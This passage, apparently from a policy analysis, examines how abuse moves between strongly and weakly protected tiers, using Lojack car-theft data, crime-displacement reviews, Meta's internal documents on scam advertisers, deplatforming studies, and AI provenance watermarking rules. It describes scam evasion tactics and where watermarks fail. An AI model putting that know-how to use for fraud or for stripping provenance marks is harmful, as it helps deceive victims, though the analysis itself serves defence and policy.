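| Other models, Lojack states | 3,873 | −298 | 236 |
| Other models, other states | 824 | +42 | 49 |

Theft of cars with Lojack fell by 48%. In states without the programme, theft of the same models rose by 52%, but from a much lower starting point. The 22 extra thefts there amount to 18% of the 119 that Lojack prevented, so most of the benefit remained.

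The timing and location of the increase fit displacement. Theft risk in the other states was flat until the programme began nearby, then rose. In the closest third of those states, the risk for Lojack models rose by 156%. Farther away, the estimated increases were smaller and could have been due to chance.

But 18% is only the displacement that Gonzalez-Navarro could detect. The true value usually lies within about two standard errors of an estimate, and for other models in the Lojack states, that range runs from 770 fewer thefts to 174 more. If all 119 prevented thefts had moved to those models, their thefts would have risen by only 3%, which the study could easily have missed.

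Gonzalez-Navarro gives a plausible reason why thieves didn't switch models. Many were probably stealing cars for parts, and a buyer who needs parts for one model has no use for another. He also checked whether thieves had shifted to other crimes. Convictions for theft in general rose by about 10% in the Lojack states, but the increase was not statistically significant and might have come from police catching more car thieves.

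Gonzalez-Navarro compared each group with its own past, and estimated that thefts of Lojack models in the protected states fell by 48%. Comparing these models with the same models in other states would have suggested a fall of 66%, because the programme had itself increased theft there. As a check, he also used only the most distant states as a comparison group, which gave a fall of 43% and left the estimated displacement unchanged.

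### Reviews of displacement and its opposite

Protection sometimes reduces crime beyond the area it covers, which criminologists call diffusion of benefits. For example, Lojack reduced theft even among American cars that didn't have it.

The largest review of the subject covers situational crime prevention, meaning measures such as locks and lighting that make crime harder or less rewarding in a particular setting. Guerette and Bowers (2009) examined more than 200 evaluations and found 102 that allowed some check for displacement or diffusion. Those 102 provided 574 observations, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing. Displacement appeared in 26% of the observations and diffusion in 27%.

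The 26% is a share of observations, not the share of prevented crime that moved. Two reviewers recorded whether each result was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, a lower standard than proving either. The center therefore recommends using the numbers only as a general guide. Only 13 evaluations had enough data to compare the size of the effects. In those, displacement was only partial when it occurred, and diffusion was slightly more likely.

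Later reviews of policing reached similar conclusions. *Spatial displacement and diffusion of benefits among geographically focused policing initiatives* (Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) combined results from 16 evaluations that had suitable data and found that diffusion of benefits into nearby areas was at least as likely as displacement. Braga, Papachristos and Hureau (2012) found a small but statistically significant diffusion of benefits across 13 studies of policing in high-crime places.

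Protecting some targets can also reduce crime against unprotected ones. On the Kirkholt public housing estate, for example, extra protection for some houses reduced burglary across the whole estate, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing. Clarke and Weisburd, in *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits*, suggest that offenders may avoid unprotected targets because they don't know how far the new protection extends. Offenders may also come to believe that the remaining crimes are no longer worth the effort.

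These findings are good evidence that crime doesn't always move elsewhere, but they are a weaker guide to how often adversaries move between tiers online, because most of the studies looked for crime in the streets next to a protected area. Guerette and Bowers found displacement in 23% of the observations that examined a change of place and 33% of those that examined a change of target. But only 14% of their observations examined a change of target, and researchers may have looked for one mainly where they already suspected it.

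Long-distance displacement is also easy to miss. A researcher will probably notice if a few dozen crimes move from one street to the next, but the same crimes spread across a whole country can't be distinguished from the ordinary variation in crime.

### What makes displacement more likely

One reason to expect displacement to be partial is that adversaries could have used the weak tier before the operator strengthened the other one. If they knew about it and stayed away, it was probably worth less to them. Suppose a scammer earns $1,000 a month in one tier and could earn $600 in another. When a safeguard closes the first tier, he moves only if he expects to earn more in the second than the move will cost him, and otherwise gives up.

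Whether an attacker moves also depends on whether he can see where the protection ends. Comparing Lojack in the United States and Mexico supports this, although the two countries differ in many other ways. Gonzalez-Navarro also found some evidence within Mexico. After the first year, owners had to pay about $100 a year to keep the service. Only 60% did, and thieves couldn't see who had paid. Lojack reduced theft risk by 51% in a car's first year and by 44% in the second. Concealing the gaps in protection may have preserved most of the benefit, though thieves may not have known that owners could let the service lapse.

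Individuals have too little reason to buy hidden protection when most of the benefit goes to others. Ayres and Levitt estimated in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* that people who installed Lojack received less than a tenth of its total benefit to society; most of it went to other car owners. An AI developer or platform that operates the whole system has less of this problem.

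Displacement is also more likely when the alternative gives the adversary nearly the same thing. Kidnapping could replace hijacking because both produced hostages, but a thief with an order for Windstar parts had little use for a different car model.

Many European payment cards carry a chip and require the customer to enter a PIN. Murdoch and colleagues found a way to make a shop's terminal accept a stolen card without the correct PIN. Florêncio and Herley argued that criminals had little reason to use it, because European shops also accepted American cards, which lacked chip-and-PIN protection at the time and were just as valuable to steal.

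Chip cards may have pushed fraud onto the internet, as people often say, because a buyer there needs only the card's details. But a rise in online fraud after chip cards arrived wouldn't prove it, because people were also spending more online. A good test would measure fraud per pound or dollar spent, both online and in shops, and compare countries that introduced chip cards at different times.

Displacement also depends on how hard it is to switch. Bennett and Wright interviewed burglars for a 1984 study, and only 43% said they would look for another opportunity if something prevented a burglary. Some took the setback as a sign of bad luck and stopped for the day. After a police crackdown in a London park, street prostitutes told Roger Matthews that they had given up because the obvious alternative was too far away.

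Moving is often much easier online. An adversary can open another account cheaply and can sometimes switch to a reseller or an open-weight model. The studies of burglary and street crime may therefore underestimate how readily people who abuse online services will move.

### Weak points that nobody attacks

In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), Florêncio and Herley doubt that most attackers look for the weakest point. They begin by noting that 20% of people in one survey had used a pet's name or a significant date as a password, yet far fewer than 20% of people fall victim to an attack on their accounts.

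Their explanation is that someone attacking millions of people doesn't know in advance who has a weak password. He has to pay for the whole attack, including all the attempts that fail. The attack is worthwhile only if

(1 − *b*) × Σ *p*ᵢ*g*ᵢ > *C*

Here *p*ᵢ is the chance that the attack works on person *i*, and *g*ᵢ is what the attacker gains if it does. The symbol Σ means adding up *p*ᵢ × *g*ᵢ for everyone he attacks. *C* is the cost of the whole attack, and *b* is the chance that a bank or other provider stops the fraud after the attacker gets in.

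Suppose 1% of people use their dog's name as their bank password. A program can find the dog's name online for 1% of people, and the bank username for 1%. If these are independent, the attack works on one person in a million. Stealing $100 from that person would bring in $100 per million people attacked. If 100 criminals try the same attack, they all break into the same account and have to share the money. Each can expect about $1 per million people, which is unlikely to cover the cost of searching for the names of a million people's dogs.

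The same reasoning applies to passwords that people use on several sites. Suppose a criminal has stolen 1,000 Facebook passwords. If 1% of the users have the same password at their bank, and he can work out the bank username for 1% of those, he has only a one in ten chance of getting into even one bank account.

This is a strong objection to the idea that adversaries will find and use every weak point. It also adds a requirement to the conditions for exploiting a weak tier. The formula *F* / (*V* + *F*) for the deterrence threshold assumed that an attempt cost almost nothing. If each attempt costs *c*, the threshold becomes

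(*F* + *c*) / (*V* + *F*)

In the earlier example of a 30-cent account and a $100 gain, adding $5 of work per attempt raises the threshold from 0.3% to 5.3%. A safeguard that fails 1% of the time would then deter the adversary.

But the objection applies less well to tiers that an operator created. People with weak passwords are scattered among everyone else, so an attacker has to search for them. Scam advertisers on Facebook could find the weak tier in Meta's rules without first trying and failing against the strong one.

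Florêncio and Herley also restrict their argument to strangers who want money. They exclude attackers who are motivated by revenge or curiosity, or who value a particular target for other reasons. Their argument therefore doesn't cover a man who posts a naked picture of a former partner, since he already knows whom he wants to hurt. It also doesn't cover someone seeking instructions for recovering a virus, who may need to succeed only once and needn't make a profit.

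*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* distinguishes scalable attacks, whose cost barely depends on the number of victims, from targeted attacks, which take effort for each victim. Spam is scalable, but a message based on research into its recipient traditionally was not. Targeted attackers reach fewer people, so they have to find the victims worth the most to them.

Profitable victims can be very difficult to find. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* gives the example of an attacker who needs one attempt in 20 to pay off, in a population where only one person in 10,000 is a profitable victim. He needs a visible sign that is about 500 times more common among profitable victims than among everyone else. For comparison, a positive mammogram is only about 14.5 times more common among women with breast cancer than among women without it.

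AI could weaken this objection by reducing *c*. If an AI can research a person and write a convincing message for a few cents, attackers can carry out at scale an attack that once took hours of human work. In the earlier example, reducing the cost of an attempt from $5 to 5 cents would lower the threshold from 5.3% to about 0.35%. Safeguards that deter adversaries by requiring work for each victim would then lose much of their effect. This follows from the model's assumptions and doesn't show how far real attackers' costs have fallen.

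Attackers would still face obstacles if attempts became cheaper. A thief with a stolen bank password has to get the money out before the bank reverses the transfer. He often needs a money mule, a person who receives the stolen money and sends it on in a form the bank can't recover. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* identifies recruiting mules, rather than stealing passwords, as the main limit on this kind of crime. Cheap tools would also be available to other criminals, so more of them would compete for the same victims.

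## Content moderation: strict checks for some advertisers, countries and violations

Outsiders can rarely tell whether abusers move to another tier when a platform strengthens one, because only the platform has the counts. Meta's advertising business is an exception, because Reuters obtained four years of internal documents in which Meta's staff compared advertisers they had checked with advertisers they hadn't. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints the stories with Meta's replies. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the documents give "a selective view" of how the company fights fraud.

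### Which advertisers have to prove who they are

Meta began checking the identity of American political advertisers in 2018. Rob Leathern, the executive who oversaw the project, expected the company to extend the checks to other advertisers, which it did piecemeal. Meta's *Verification and Transparency Requirements for Advertisers Targeting Users in India* (2025) covers only securities and investments. In *Verification and Transparency Requirements for Select Advertisers Delivering Ads to Thailand*, Hyde-Carter (2025) announced checks for advertisers who meet Meta's risk criteria.

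| Where the advertisement runs | Advertisers who must prove their identity |
|---|---|
| United States | Political advertisers, since 2018 |
| Taiwan and Singapore | All advertisers |
| India | Advertisers of securities and investments, since 2025 |
| Thailand | Advertisers who meet Meta's risk criteria, since 2025 |

Meta can also demand proof because of other factors, such as the advertiser's record and whether scammers tend to abuse that type of advertisement, according to its *Fighting Scammers and Protecting People With New Technology and Partnerships* (2026). Japan's communications ministry wanted more detail from five large platforms, including Meta. All five said that they verify advertisers according to risk, but none explained which risks led to which checks, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *なりすまし詐欺広告、総務省が大手5社から聞き取り SNS投資詐欺は9月483件まで減少* (2026). A scammer can find out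 whether he needs an identity document by trying to place an advertisement, though vague criteria may still deter a few scammers, as hidden Lojack transmitters deterred car thieves.

An internal analysis, done while Taiwan was tightening its rules, found that unverified advertisers produced twice as much problematic advertising as those who had submitted their details. Part of that gap is probably self-selection, since fraudsters have good reason not to identify themselves. The gap therefore doesn't show how much fraud would be prevented by requiring verification from every advertiser.

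Meta's staff expected universal checks to reduce scams, and thought the company could introduce them in any country within six weeks. The obstacle was cost, which they estimated at about $2 billion plus up to 4.8% of revenue. A vendor that verifies advertisers for Google quoted at least $20 per advertiser, which one document described as too expensive. Meta says it turned the vendor down because the vendor's process was too slow.

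Google announced in 2020 that it would verify all its advertisers, and says it has now verified more than 90% of them. In April 2025 Meta's staff reviewed online communities where fraudsters discuss their trade and concluded that "it is easier to advertise scams on Meta platforms than Google." They gave no reasons, so verification may not explain the difference.

### How Meta ranked scams

In 2022 Meta classed scam advertisements as a "low severity" problem that caused a bad user experience. It told staff to focus on scammers impersonating celebrities or well-known brands, because those scams might upset public figures and advertisers. A victim of a fake investment loses the same amount whether or not the advertisement shows a celebrity, but the celebrity can make trouble for Meta. Yusaku Maezawa, a Japanese entrepreneur, sued the company over fake advertisements that used his name and likeness.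 He lost in November 2026, partly because the judge thought Meta's corrective measures made an injunction unnecessary, according to *Tokyo Court Dismisses Suit against Meta over Fake Ads* (2026).

In October 2024 Meta executives presented Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, with a plan to concentrate on countries where they feared regulatory action soon. The plan put some scam victims in a lower tier solely because their countries' regulators were passive.

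Meta was also more lenient with advertisers that brought in more revenue. It blocked a small advertiser only after at least eight flags for promoting financial fraud, while some "High Value Accounts" could collect more than 500 strikes without being shut down. In early 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers was told not to cost the company more than 0.15% of its revenue, although Stone says this was not a hard limit.

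Meta estimated that scams and other banned advertising would bring in 10.1% of its 2024 revenue. According to The Record's *Meta says it culled millions of scam ads*, David Agranovich, who directs Meta's work on disrupting threats, called that figure "misleading" because it included advertisements that didn't break its scam rules, but he didn't offer another figure.

### Taiwan makes verification compulsory

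Taiwan passed a law in 2023 requiring platforms to verify advertisers of financial products. Meta asked for more time and got it, but regulators were not satisfied and extended the requirement to all advertisers in 2024. They told Meta they would fine it $180,000 for every unverified scam advertisement. Staff calculated that the fines would exceed Meta's total profits in Taiwan, and the company rushed to comply.

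Meta calculated that about 18% of its advertising in Taiwan, worth $342 million a year, broke its rules against false advertising or banned products. In its tests, verifying advertisers immediately reduced scam advertisements in markets such as Taiwan and Singapore by as much as 29%. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs told Reuters that investment scam advertisements had fallen by 96% and impersonation by 94%.

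Meta's figure measures the effect of verification alone, soon after it began. The ministry's figures cover a whole year in which Taiwan also scanned Meta's advertisements with its own AI system, opened a portal for citizens' reports and fined Meta about $590,000 for four violations. They also cover only two kinds of scam. If, hypothetically, those two had made up 30% of all scam advertisements and fallen by 95%, while every other kind stayed the same, the total would have fallen by 28.5%, very close to Meta's figure. Reuters gives only percentages, not the counts needed to check whether this explains the difference.

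A scammer who switched from fake investments to fake handbags would also widen the difference, because he would drop out of the ministry's figures but not Meta's.

### Where the blocked advertisements went

Many scammers advertise in several countries. They select the countries, and Meta's system chooses which users see the advertisement. Suppose a scammer spends $1,000 a day on users in Taiwan, Thailand and Brazil. If he can no longer advertise in Taiwan, the system can spend all $1,000 on the other two countries without any action from him, and he may not notice the change.

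Meta's experiments found that this was happening. The company recovered much of the revenue it had lost in Taiwan, because the same advertisements ran more often elsewhere. Staff wrote that offenders who had to verify in only one country "will shift their harm to other countries", but the experiments had found that Meta's own algorithms were doing the shifting. Meta could therefore have stopped this part of the problem by blocking an advertisement everywhere once its advertiser failed to verify in Taiwan.

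Some scammers presumably chose to avoid Taiwan, which was easy to do. In November 2025 the Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz tested Meta's rules by placing advertisements asking whether people wanted to earn 10% a week on their money. Meta's system wouldn't let him target Taiwan or Singapore, so he targeted the United States, Britain, the European Union, India and Brazil. He chose India and Brazil because Meta's tools suggested that users there would be cheaper to reach. The advertisements appeared to more than 20,000 people.

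India should have been difficult too, since Meta had announced identity checks for investment advertisements there months earlier. Perhaps the system didn't recognise these as investment advertisements, or the requirement didn't yet apply to the account he was using. A rule that depends on an advertisement's subject works only if the platform classifies the subject correctly. Taiwan's rule avoids that problem because it covers everyone.

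Nobody has published the figures needed to work out what share of Taiwan's scam advertisements moved. "Much of the lost revenue" describes money rather than the number of advertisements or victims. Meta's staff still concluded that, without global verification, the company would be relocating scams more than fighting them. They also warned that regulators in the newly affected countries would probably crack down too.

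### Cleaning up what regulators could see

At about the same time, Japan's regulators were pressing Meta over scam advertisements, and Meta feared that they would demand universal verification too. Its staff therefore repeated the searches that people in Japan were making in Meta's public Ad Library and deleted the scams they found. They wanted to make such advertisements "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists".

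Staff soon reported that the searches had found fewer than 100 scam advertisements in a week and none in the last four days. A prominent member of Japan's ruling party said publicly that fraudulent advertisements were decreasing, and Japan didn't impose the rule Meta feared.

The deletions did remove scams from the platform, as Stone says, but afterwards regulators could learn little from their searches about the scams that remained. Suppose there are 10,000 scam advertisements and the regulators' usual keywords find 500 of them. Deleting those 500 reduces the regulators' count to zero but the total by only 5%.

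Meta then made the method part of a "general global playbook" and compiled lists of likely search terms for other countries. It also changed the library so that its systems rechecked an advertisement whenever it appeared in a new search. This is the clearest known case of enforcement depending on salience, because a search triggered the second check regardless of how much harm the advertisement was doing.

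Reported cases of investment fraud on social media in Japan rose from 352 in January 2025 to 1,326 in December, after the clean-up. Meta's share of that increase is unknown. The police figures cover every platform. Among cases that began with an advertisement in 2025, YouTube was the most common source.

The figures for 2026 also allow a rough check of whether scammers moved from advertisements to ordinary posts, which need no advertising account, to avoid the stricter checks. Cases that began with a post were about five times as common in the first half of 2026 as a year earlier, which could reflect such a move. Cases that began with an advertisement also rose, by 165%, so scammers were hardly abandoning advertisements. Advertisement cases peaked in March and post cases in April. Both then fell, and by September the monthly total was 483, about 40% of the figure a year earlier.

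If scammers had simply been switching from advertisements to posts, post cases should have kept rising. They may have turned to something these statistics don't cover. The ministry warned that stricter measures at one company could move the harm to another service.

### Accounts with extra protection

Scammers on Meta's platforms could also rent accounts that faced weaker checks. Meta sells most of its Chinese advertising through 11 large agencies. Its automated systems often shut down an advertisement from an ordinary account as soon as they flag it, but a flagged advertisement from one of these agencies' accounts keeps running until a person reviews it, which may take days or never happen. Meta calls this "mistake prevention". According to one internal document, the delay was long enough for scammers "to accomplish their objectives".

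Horwitz used such accounts for his test. He told three resellers that he intended to break Meta's rules, and all three accepted him for a slightly higher commission and a sign-up fee of $30 or less. When he tried an advertisement without an agency, Meta's systems quickly stopped it. One reporter's experience can't establish how often this happens, but Meta's own data suggest that advertisers who break the rules use agency accounts heavily. In May 2025, staff sampled 800 Chinese advertising accounts that had produced $28 million of prohibited advertising in a month. More than 75% of the spending came from accounts with the agencies' protections.

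Staff proposed closing the worst accounts, which were responsible for $2.8 million a month, and predicted that the advertisers would soon move to accounts that were still open. "It's likely the revenue will return," they wrote. Reuters doesn't report whether this happened. Stone said the figures weren't final and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts.

Meta's crackdown in China is more informative because the company tightened enforcement and then relaxed it. In 2024, a special team reduced the share of Chinese advertising revenue that came from scams and other banned content from 19% to 9% in about six months. Meta then disbanded the team and began admitting new agencies again. By mid-2025, the share had risen to about 16%.

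Abuse fell after one change in enforcement and rose after another, a pattern that is harder to attribute to other causes than a single fall would be. Much of the later abuse came from new agencies, so the scammers behind it may not have been the ones who had left. The figures also don't show whether any of those who left used other platforms or accounts registered outside China in the meantime.

Meta disputes part of this account. Stone says that the team was always temporary and that Zuckerberg told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide. According to *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals ‘disappointing’ ad fraud epidemic* (Lazarus, 2025), Stone also said on Meta's Threads that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by well over 50% in 15 months. Reports can fall because there are fewer scams, scams are more convincing, or users have stopped reporting them.

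### What Meta changed in 2026

Verified advertisers brought in 55% of Meta's advertising revenue in 2024, and the company aims to raise that share to 90% by the end of 2026. It is also tightening its rules on intermediaries. According to *Updating Our Transparency Requirements for Ad-Buying Solutions* (Medina, 2026), developers and agencies may not combine several advertisers in one account unless they meet certain conditions or have Meta's written approval. That should make it easier to see who is behind an advertisement, though large agencies are the most likely to get exceptions.

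MediaPost's *Facebook Launches Free Anti-Fraud Badge* (2026) describes a new badge for ordinary users that requires a facial-recognition check. The badge is optional, so it helps honest people prove who they are but doesn't stop scammers from using Facebook without one.

A higher verified share protects users less if scammers can get verified. Propellerfish, a consultancy that Meta hired to study its Chinese business, found that fraudsters were using AI to make fake documents in case Meta asked for them. In late 2024, newly verified Chinese reseller agencies were bringing in advertising worth $240 million a year, and half of it broke Meta's safety rules. Meta later stopped verifying new resellers.

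Verification also doesn't control what happens after a user clicks on an advertisement. A scammer can submit an advertisement that links to a harmless page, wait for approval, and then replace the page's contents. Meta told the Japanese ministry that it reviews an advertisement again, where necessary, if the advertisement or the link changes. Only Google and LY Corporation, the owner of Yahoo Japan, said they also watch for changes to the page behind an unchanged link.

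The European Commission preliminarily found in December 2026 that the risk from scam advertisements had remained "largely unchanged" through Meta's first four annual assessments. Those assessments can't reflect everything Meta did in 2026.

### Extra review for famous users

Meta's protection for its advertising agencies resembles cross-check, an older programme for celebrities and politicians. Posts by selected users stayed up while staff reviewed them again, even if Meta's first assessment had found a violation. In 2022 the Oversight Board, a body that Meta created and funds to review its moderation, found that these additional reviews took more than five days on average. It concluded that the programme served Meta's business interests more directly than its stated commitment to human rights.

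The delay could do great damage. In 2019 a famous footballer posted intimate pictures of a woman without her consent. They stayed up for more than a day, and The Wall Street Journal later reported that 56 million people had seen them.

Salient outputs don't always get the strongest safeguards. Under cross-check, Meta was slower to remove celebrities' posts, even though many people saw them, because wrongly removing them would also attract attention. Wrongly deleting a president's post would quickly make news, whereas few people would notice if Meta wrongly deleted a stranger's. An operator that wants to avoid embarrassment will therefore strengthen safeguards where a missed violation would make news, but weaken them where a wrongful removal would make news.

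Scammers who aren't famous can still steal an account that people trust. Reuters describes how a hacker took over the Facebook account of a Royal Canadian Air Force recruiter in October 2024 and used it to promote a cryptocurrency scam to her friends. She estimates that Meta received more than 100 reports, but the account stayed up for over a month, and one former colleague lost C$40,000. She had no special status with Meta. The hacker exploited her friends' trust in her and Meta's slow response to reports.

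### Less searching for less severe violations

Slow responses to users' reports became more important in January 2025, when Meta began relying more on those reports to find less severe violations. Meta still acts on lesser violations that people report, so a letter from Senator Blackburn's office overstates the change when it describes Meta as no longer removing or demoting content except in "the most extreme circumstances".

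User reports seem to have been a weak safeguard at Meta. In 2023 its staff estimated that users were sending about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters messaging them, and that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of these reports. It hoped to reduce that share to 75%. These estimates predate the 2025 policy and concern fraud, which Meta now places in the high-severity group. But Meta may not handle reports of bullying much better.

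Meta publishes estimates of prevalence, the share of views that go to violating content, based on samples that reviewers label. In the first quarter after the change, prevalence on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09% for violent and graphic content, and from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08% for bullying and harassment. Meanwhile, enforcement mistakes in the United States, which the policy was meant to reduce, fell by about half.

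So the weaker safeguard seems to have let through somewhat more abuse. Meta attributed the increases partly to a burst of violating posts in March and, for violent content, partly to its effort to make fewer mistakes. Prevalence rose again in several categories later in the year, but those figures can't be compared directly with the earlier ones because Meta had changed how it trained the reviewers who label the samples. The figures also don't show whether anyone moved from severe violations to milder ones. It's hard to see why many people would, since insulting a classmate doesn't achieve what sharing terrorist propaganda does.

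Severity ratings can also conceal tiering by salience. Meta treated scams as a "low severity" problem in 2022 and a high-severity one by January 2025. Regulators had put more pressure on Meta in that time, but the harm to victims who lost their savings was the same.

### Smaller languages

Platforms also moderate some languages and countries much more thoroughly than others. The Wall Street Journal reported, based on leaked documents, that only 13% of the hours Facebook's staff and contractors spent on false or misleading content in 2020 went to material from outside the United States. More than 90% of Facebook's users lived outside the United States and Canada.

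In 2022, the campaign group Global Witness tested Facebook's moderation by submitting eight advertisements in Burmese that contained hate speech against the Rohingya, a persecuted minority in Myanmar. Facebook approved all eight, and the group withdrew them before anyone saw them. In a similar test in Kenya, Facebook approved hateful advertisements in English as well as Swahili, so a lack of reviewers who know the language can't fully explain the approvals.

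These tests show that a weak tier exists, but an abuser often can't choose it. Someone who wants to stir up hatred in Ohio gains nothing by writing in Burmese, because his audience couldn't read it. Most people who post abuse in a poorly moderated language probably speak it already and never faced the stricter checks. Their abuse is no less harmful to the people whose language the platform has neglected, and better moderation in English would neither cause nor fix that harm.

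### Groups that move to another platform

Extremist groups offer better evidence of movement, because researchers can often track the same people from one service to another. In March 2018 Facebook removed Britain First, a far-right group with about 1.8 million followers. The group moved to Gab, a smaller network with looser rules, but more than 99% of its audience didn't follow. It had only about 11,000 followers on Gab when Nouri, Lorenzo-Dus and Watkin studied it for *Following the Whack-a-Mole* (2019).

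Bans can also work without driving abuse into the rest of a platform. In 2015 Reddit, a site made up of thousands of forums, closed two of them, one devoted to mocking fat people and the other to racism. Chandrasekharan and colleagues found in *You Can't Stay Here* (2017) that many of the forums' users left Reddit. Those who stayed used at least 80% less hate speech than before, and the forums they moved to did not become noticeably more hateful. The study didn't cover what the people who left did on other sites.

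*Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2021) examined two Reddit communities that moved to independent websites they had set up. One consisted of Donald Trump's supporters and the other of "incels", men who resent women for rejecting them. Both communities shrank, attracted fewer newcomers and posted less after the move, but the Trump supporters who remained became more hostile and showed more signs of radicalisation. Similarly, *Understanding the Effect of Deplatforming on Social Networks* (Ali and colleagues, 2021) reported that people who joined Gab after Twitter or Reddit suspended them posted more often and more abusively, but to a smaller potential audience.

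How much a group loses by moving therefore depends on what it wanted from the larger platform. A movement looking for recruits or donations loses most of the people it might have reached. Five people planning an attack don't need an audience of 1.8 million, and a small service with few moderators may suit them better.

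## Provenance: strong marks on some AI-made content and weak marks on the rest

A platform has to identify AI-made content before it can label it or treat it differently. Software can guess from the look of a picture or the style of a text, but many developers now also have their systems add provenance marks, which record where a picture, recording or text came from. These marks don't prevent anyone from making content, and they help only if they last until somebody checks for them.

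### Labels, signed metadata and watermarks

A visible label is a word, logo or icon on or beside the content. Signed metadata records in the file which tool made it and when, with a cryptographic signature that lets software detect tampering. The usual format is Content Credentials, an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. A hidden watermark is part of the content itself. One example is SynthID, which Google DeepMind developed and OpenAI has adopted for images and audio.

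| Mark | What it survives | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Visible label | Copying, if it is part of the picture; a label beside the content stays behind on the platform | Anyone |
| Signed metadata | Passing on the original file, but often not an upload, conversion or screenshot | Anyone with free checking software |
| Hidden watermark | Most everyday handling, but not extensive changes | Anyone with access to the right detector |

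According to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), the company puts both signed metadata and a watermark on its images because metadata carries more detail and a watermark lasts better.

A text watermark has to lie in the choice of words, because text has no pixels in which to hide a pattern. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of one) a probability, then picks one at random using those probabilities. OpenAI's method, textGrain, prepares several altered versions of the probabilities, each favouring different tokens, and a secret key determines which version the model draws from. The versions average out to the original probabilities, so the text shouldn't get worse. A detector with the key checks whether the words follow the pattern more often than they would by chance.

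The watermark works only where a passage could be worded in many ways, so it does poorly on short answers, code and mathematics. Detection also varies by language. OpenAI tested it on 500 prompts in each of the EU's 24 official languages, with the detector set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked texts. It detected 69% of marked texts in Spanish and 42% in Romanian. OpenAI strengthened the watermark for languages where detection was below 60%.

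Few people outside the companies can check text for these watermarks. OpenAI considers applications for access from research and academic institutions. Anthropic's detector is open to a wider group, including regulators, police, journalists and fact-checkers, but not to the general public, according to the company's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*.

With a public detector, an adversary can check at home whether a text or picture would pass as unmarked, whereas the terrorists Chakrabarti and Strauss describe had to take a flight to learn how the airport classified them. Keeping the detector private denies adversaries this easy test, but then it can't warn the person reading the text.

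Signed metadata has a different weakness, because a signature is only as trustworthy as the product that signs. C2PA (2025) describes a public list of approved certificate issuers that software can check before trusting a signature. C2PA also gives each approved product an assurance level, which the Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program* defines as the level of confidence that what the product signs reflects its intended behaviour. *How to Submit to the C2PA Conformance Program*, a guide from the certificate vendor SSL.com, describes two levels. Level 1 has more flexible requirements, and Level 2 requires stricter controls, some built into hardware.

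A higher level makes false signatures harder to produce, but it doesn't make metadata last longer. The level matters most when someone wants to pass off a fake as a genuine, signed photograph. Unless the viewer's software shows the level, a Level 1 signature looks as good as a Level 2 one, so a forger only has to get past the easier Level 1 requirements.

### Coverage by medium, product and provider

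The strength of OpenAI's marks depends on the type of content, the product and the region. Images from ChatGPT and the API carry signed metadata and a watermark, while audio carries only a watermark. ChatGPT's text carries a watermark only in the EU, where the law requires one, and API customers anywhere get one in their text only if they turn it on. Some models that OpenAI will soon retire don't mark their output, and coverage through Microsoft Azure varies by model.

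Anthropic faces the same law but watermarks text from supported models worldwide, in its apps, its API and the cloud services that resell them. Six older models may not carry the watermark reliably under some settings. Anthropic has therefore strengthened its minimum safeguard everywhere, while OpenAI has done so mainly where it had to. The difference matters most for the API, because anyone producing thousands of texts will probably use software rather than type into ChatGPT.

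Google used to vary its visible mark by subscription price. When it launched the image generator Nano Banana Pro, it put a small sparkle on pictures made by free users and Pro subscribers, but not on those made by subscribers to the more expensive Ultra plan. Tech Buzz Ireland's *Google Introduces Nano Banana Pro* reproduces Google's explanation that professionals need a "clean visual canvas". That is a sensible commercial reason, but forgers also want pictures without a visible mark.

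In August 2026, Google began letting users of its Gemini app turn off the visible mark, except in countries where the law requires it. SynthID and signed metadata stay on, according to Thurrott's *Google Gemini users can now hide watermarks on their AI-generated media*. The gap between the plans closed because the lower tiers lost a safeguard, although the hidden marks still give every picture the same minimum protection.

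These differences are small compared with the gap between companies that mark their content and tools that don't. The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID* points out that OpenAI's marks have no effect on imagery from other tools. Those tools include open-weight models that people run on their own computers.

### How California and the EU draw the tiers

California's AI Transparency Act originally set a tier by size, covering companies whose generative systems had more than one million monthly visitors or users (California Legislature, *California AI Transparency Act*, 2025). The press and regulators watch these companies most closely, and a maker of fakes could use a smaller company's system instead. The Act took effect on 2 August 2026, and the state amended it on 30 September, with immediate effect.

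The amendment, SB 1000, removed the threshold. The Act now applies to anyone who makes a generative system that is publicly accessible in California, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). Providers must put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio where technically feasible, and it must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove. They no longer have to offer users a visible label. The governor also signed a ban on deleting digital watermarks the same day, according to the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026).

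SB 1000 left other tiers in place. Text is still exempt, even though the definition of a generative system includes text generators, as TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* explains. Assistive technology is exempt until 2029. Providers also don't have to monitor what their licensees do. If a provider learns that an identifiable licensee has altered a system so that it no longer complies, the provider has 72 hours to end the licence or notify the licensee. A notified licensee then has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it. Someone who privately alters a downloaded copy is unlikely to receive such a notice.

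Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act is broader and requires providers to mark text as well as images, audio and video in machine-readable form. It has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026 and, after a short grace period described in Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), to older ones since 2 December. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. According to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, providers don't have to mark content that was already circulating before August, although the Commission recommends it where feasible.

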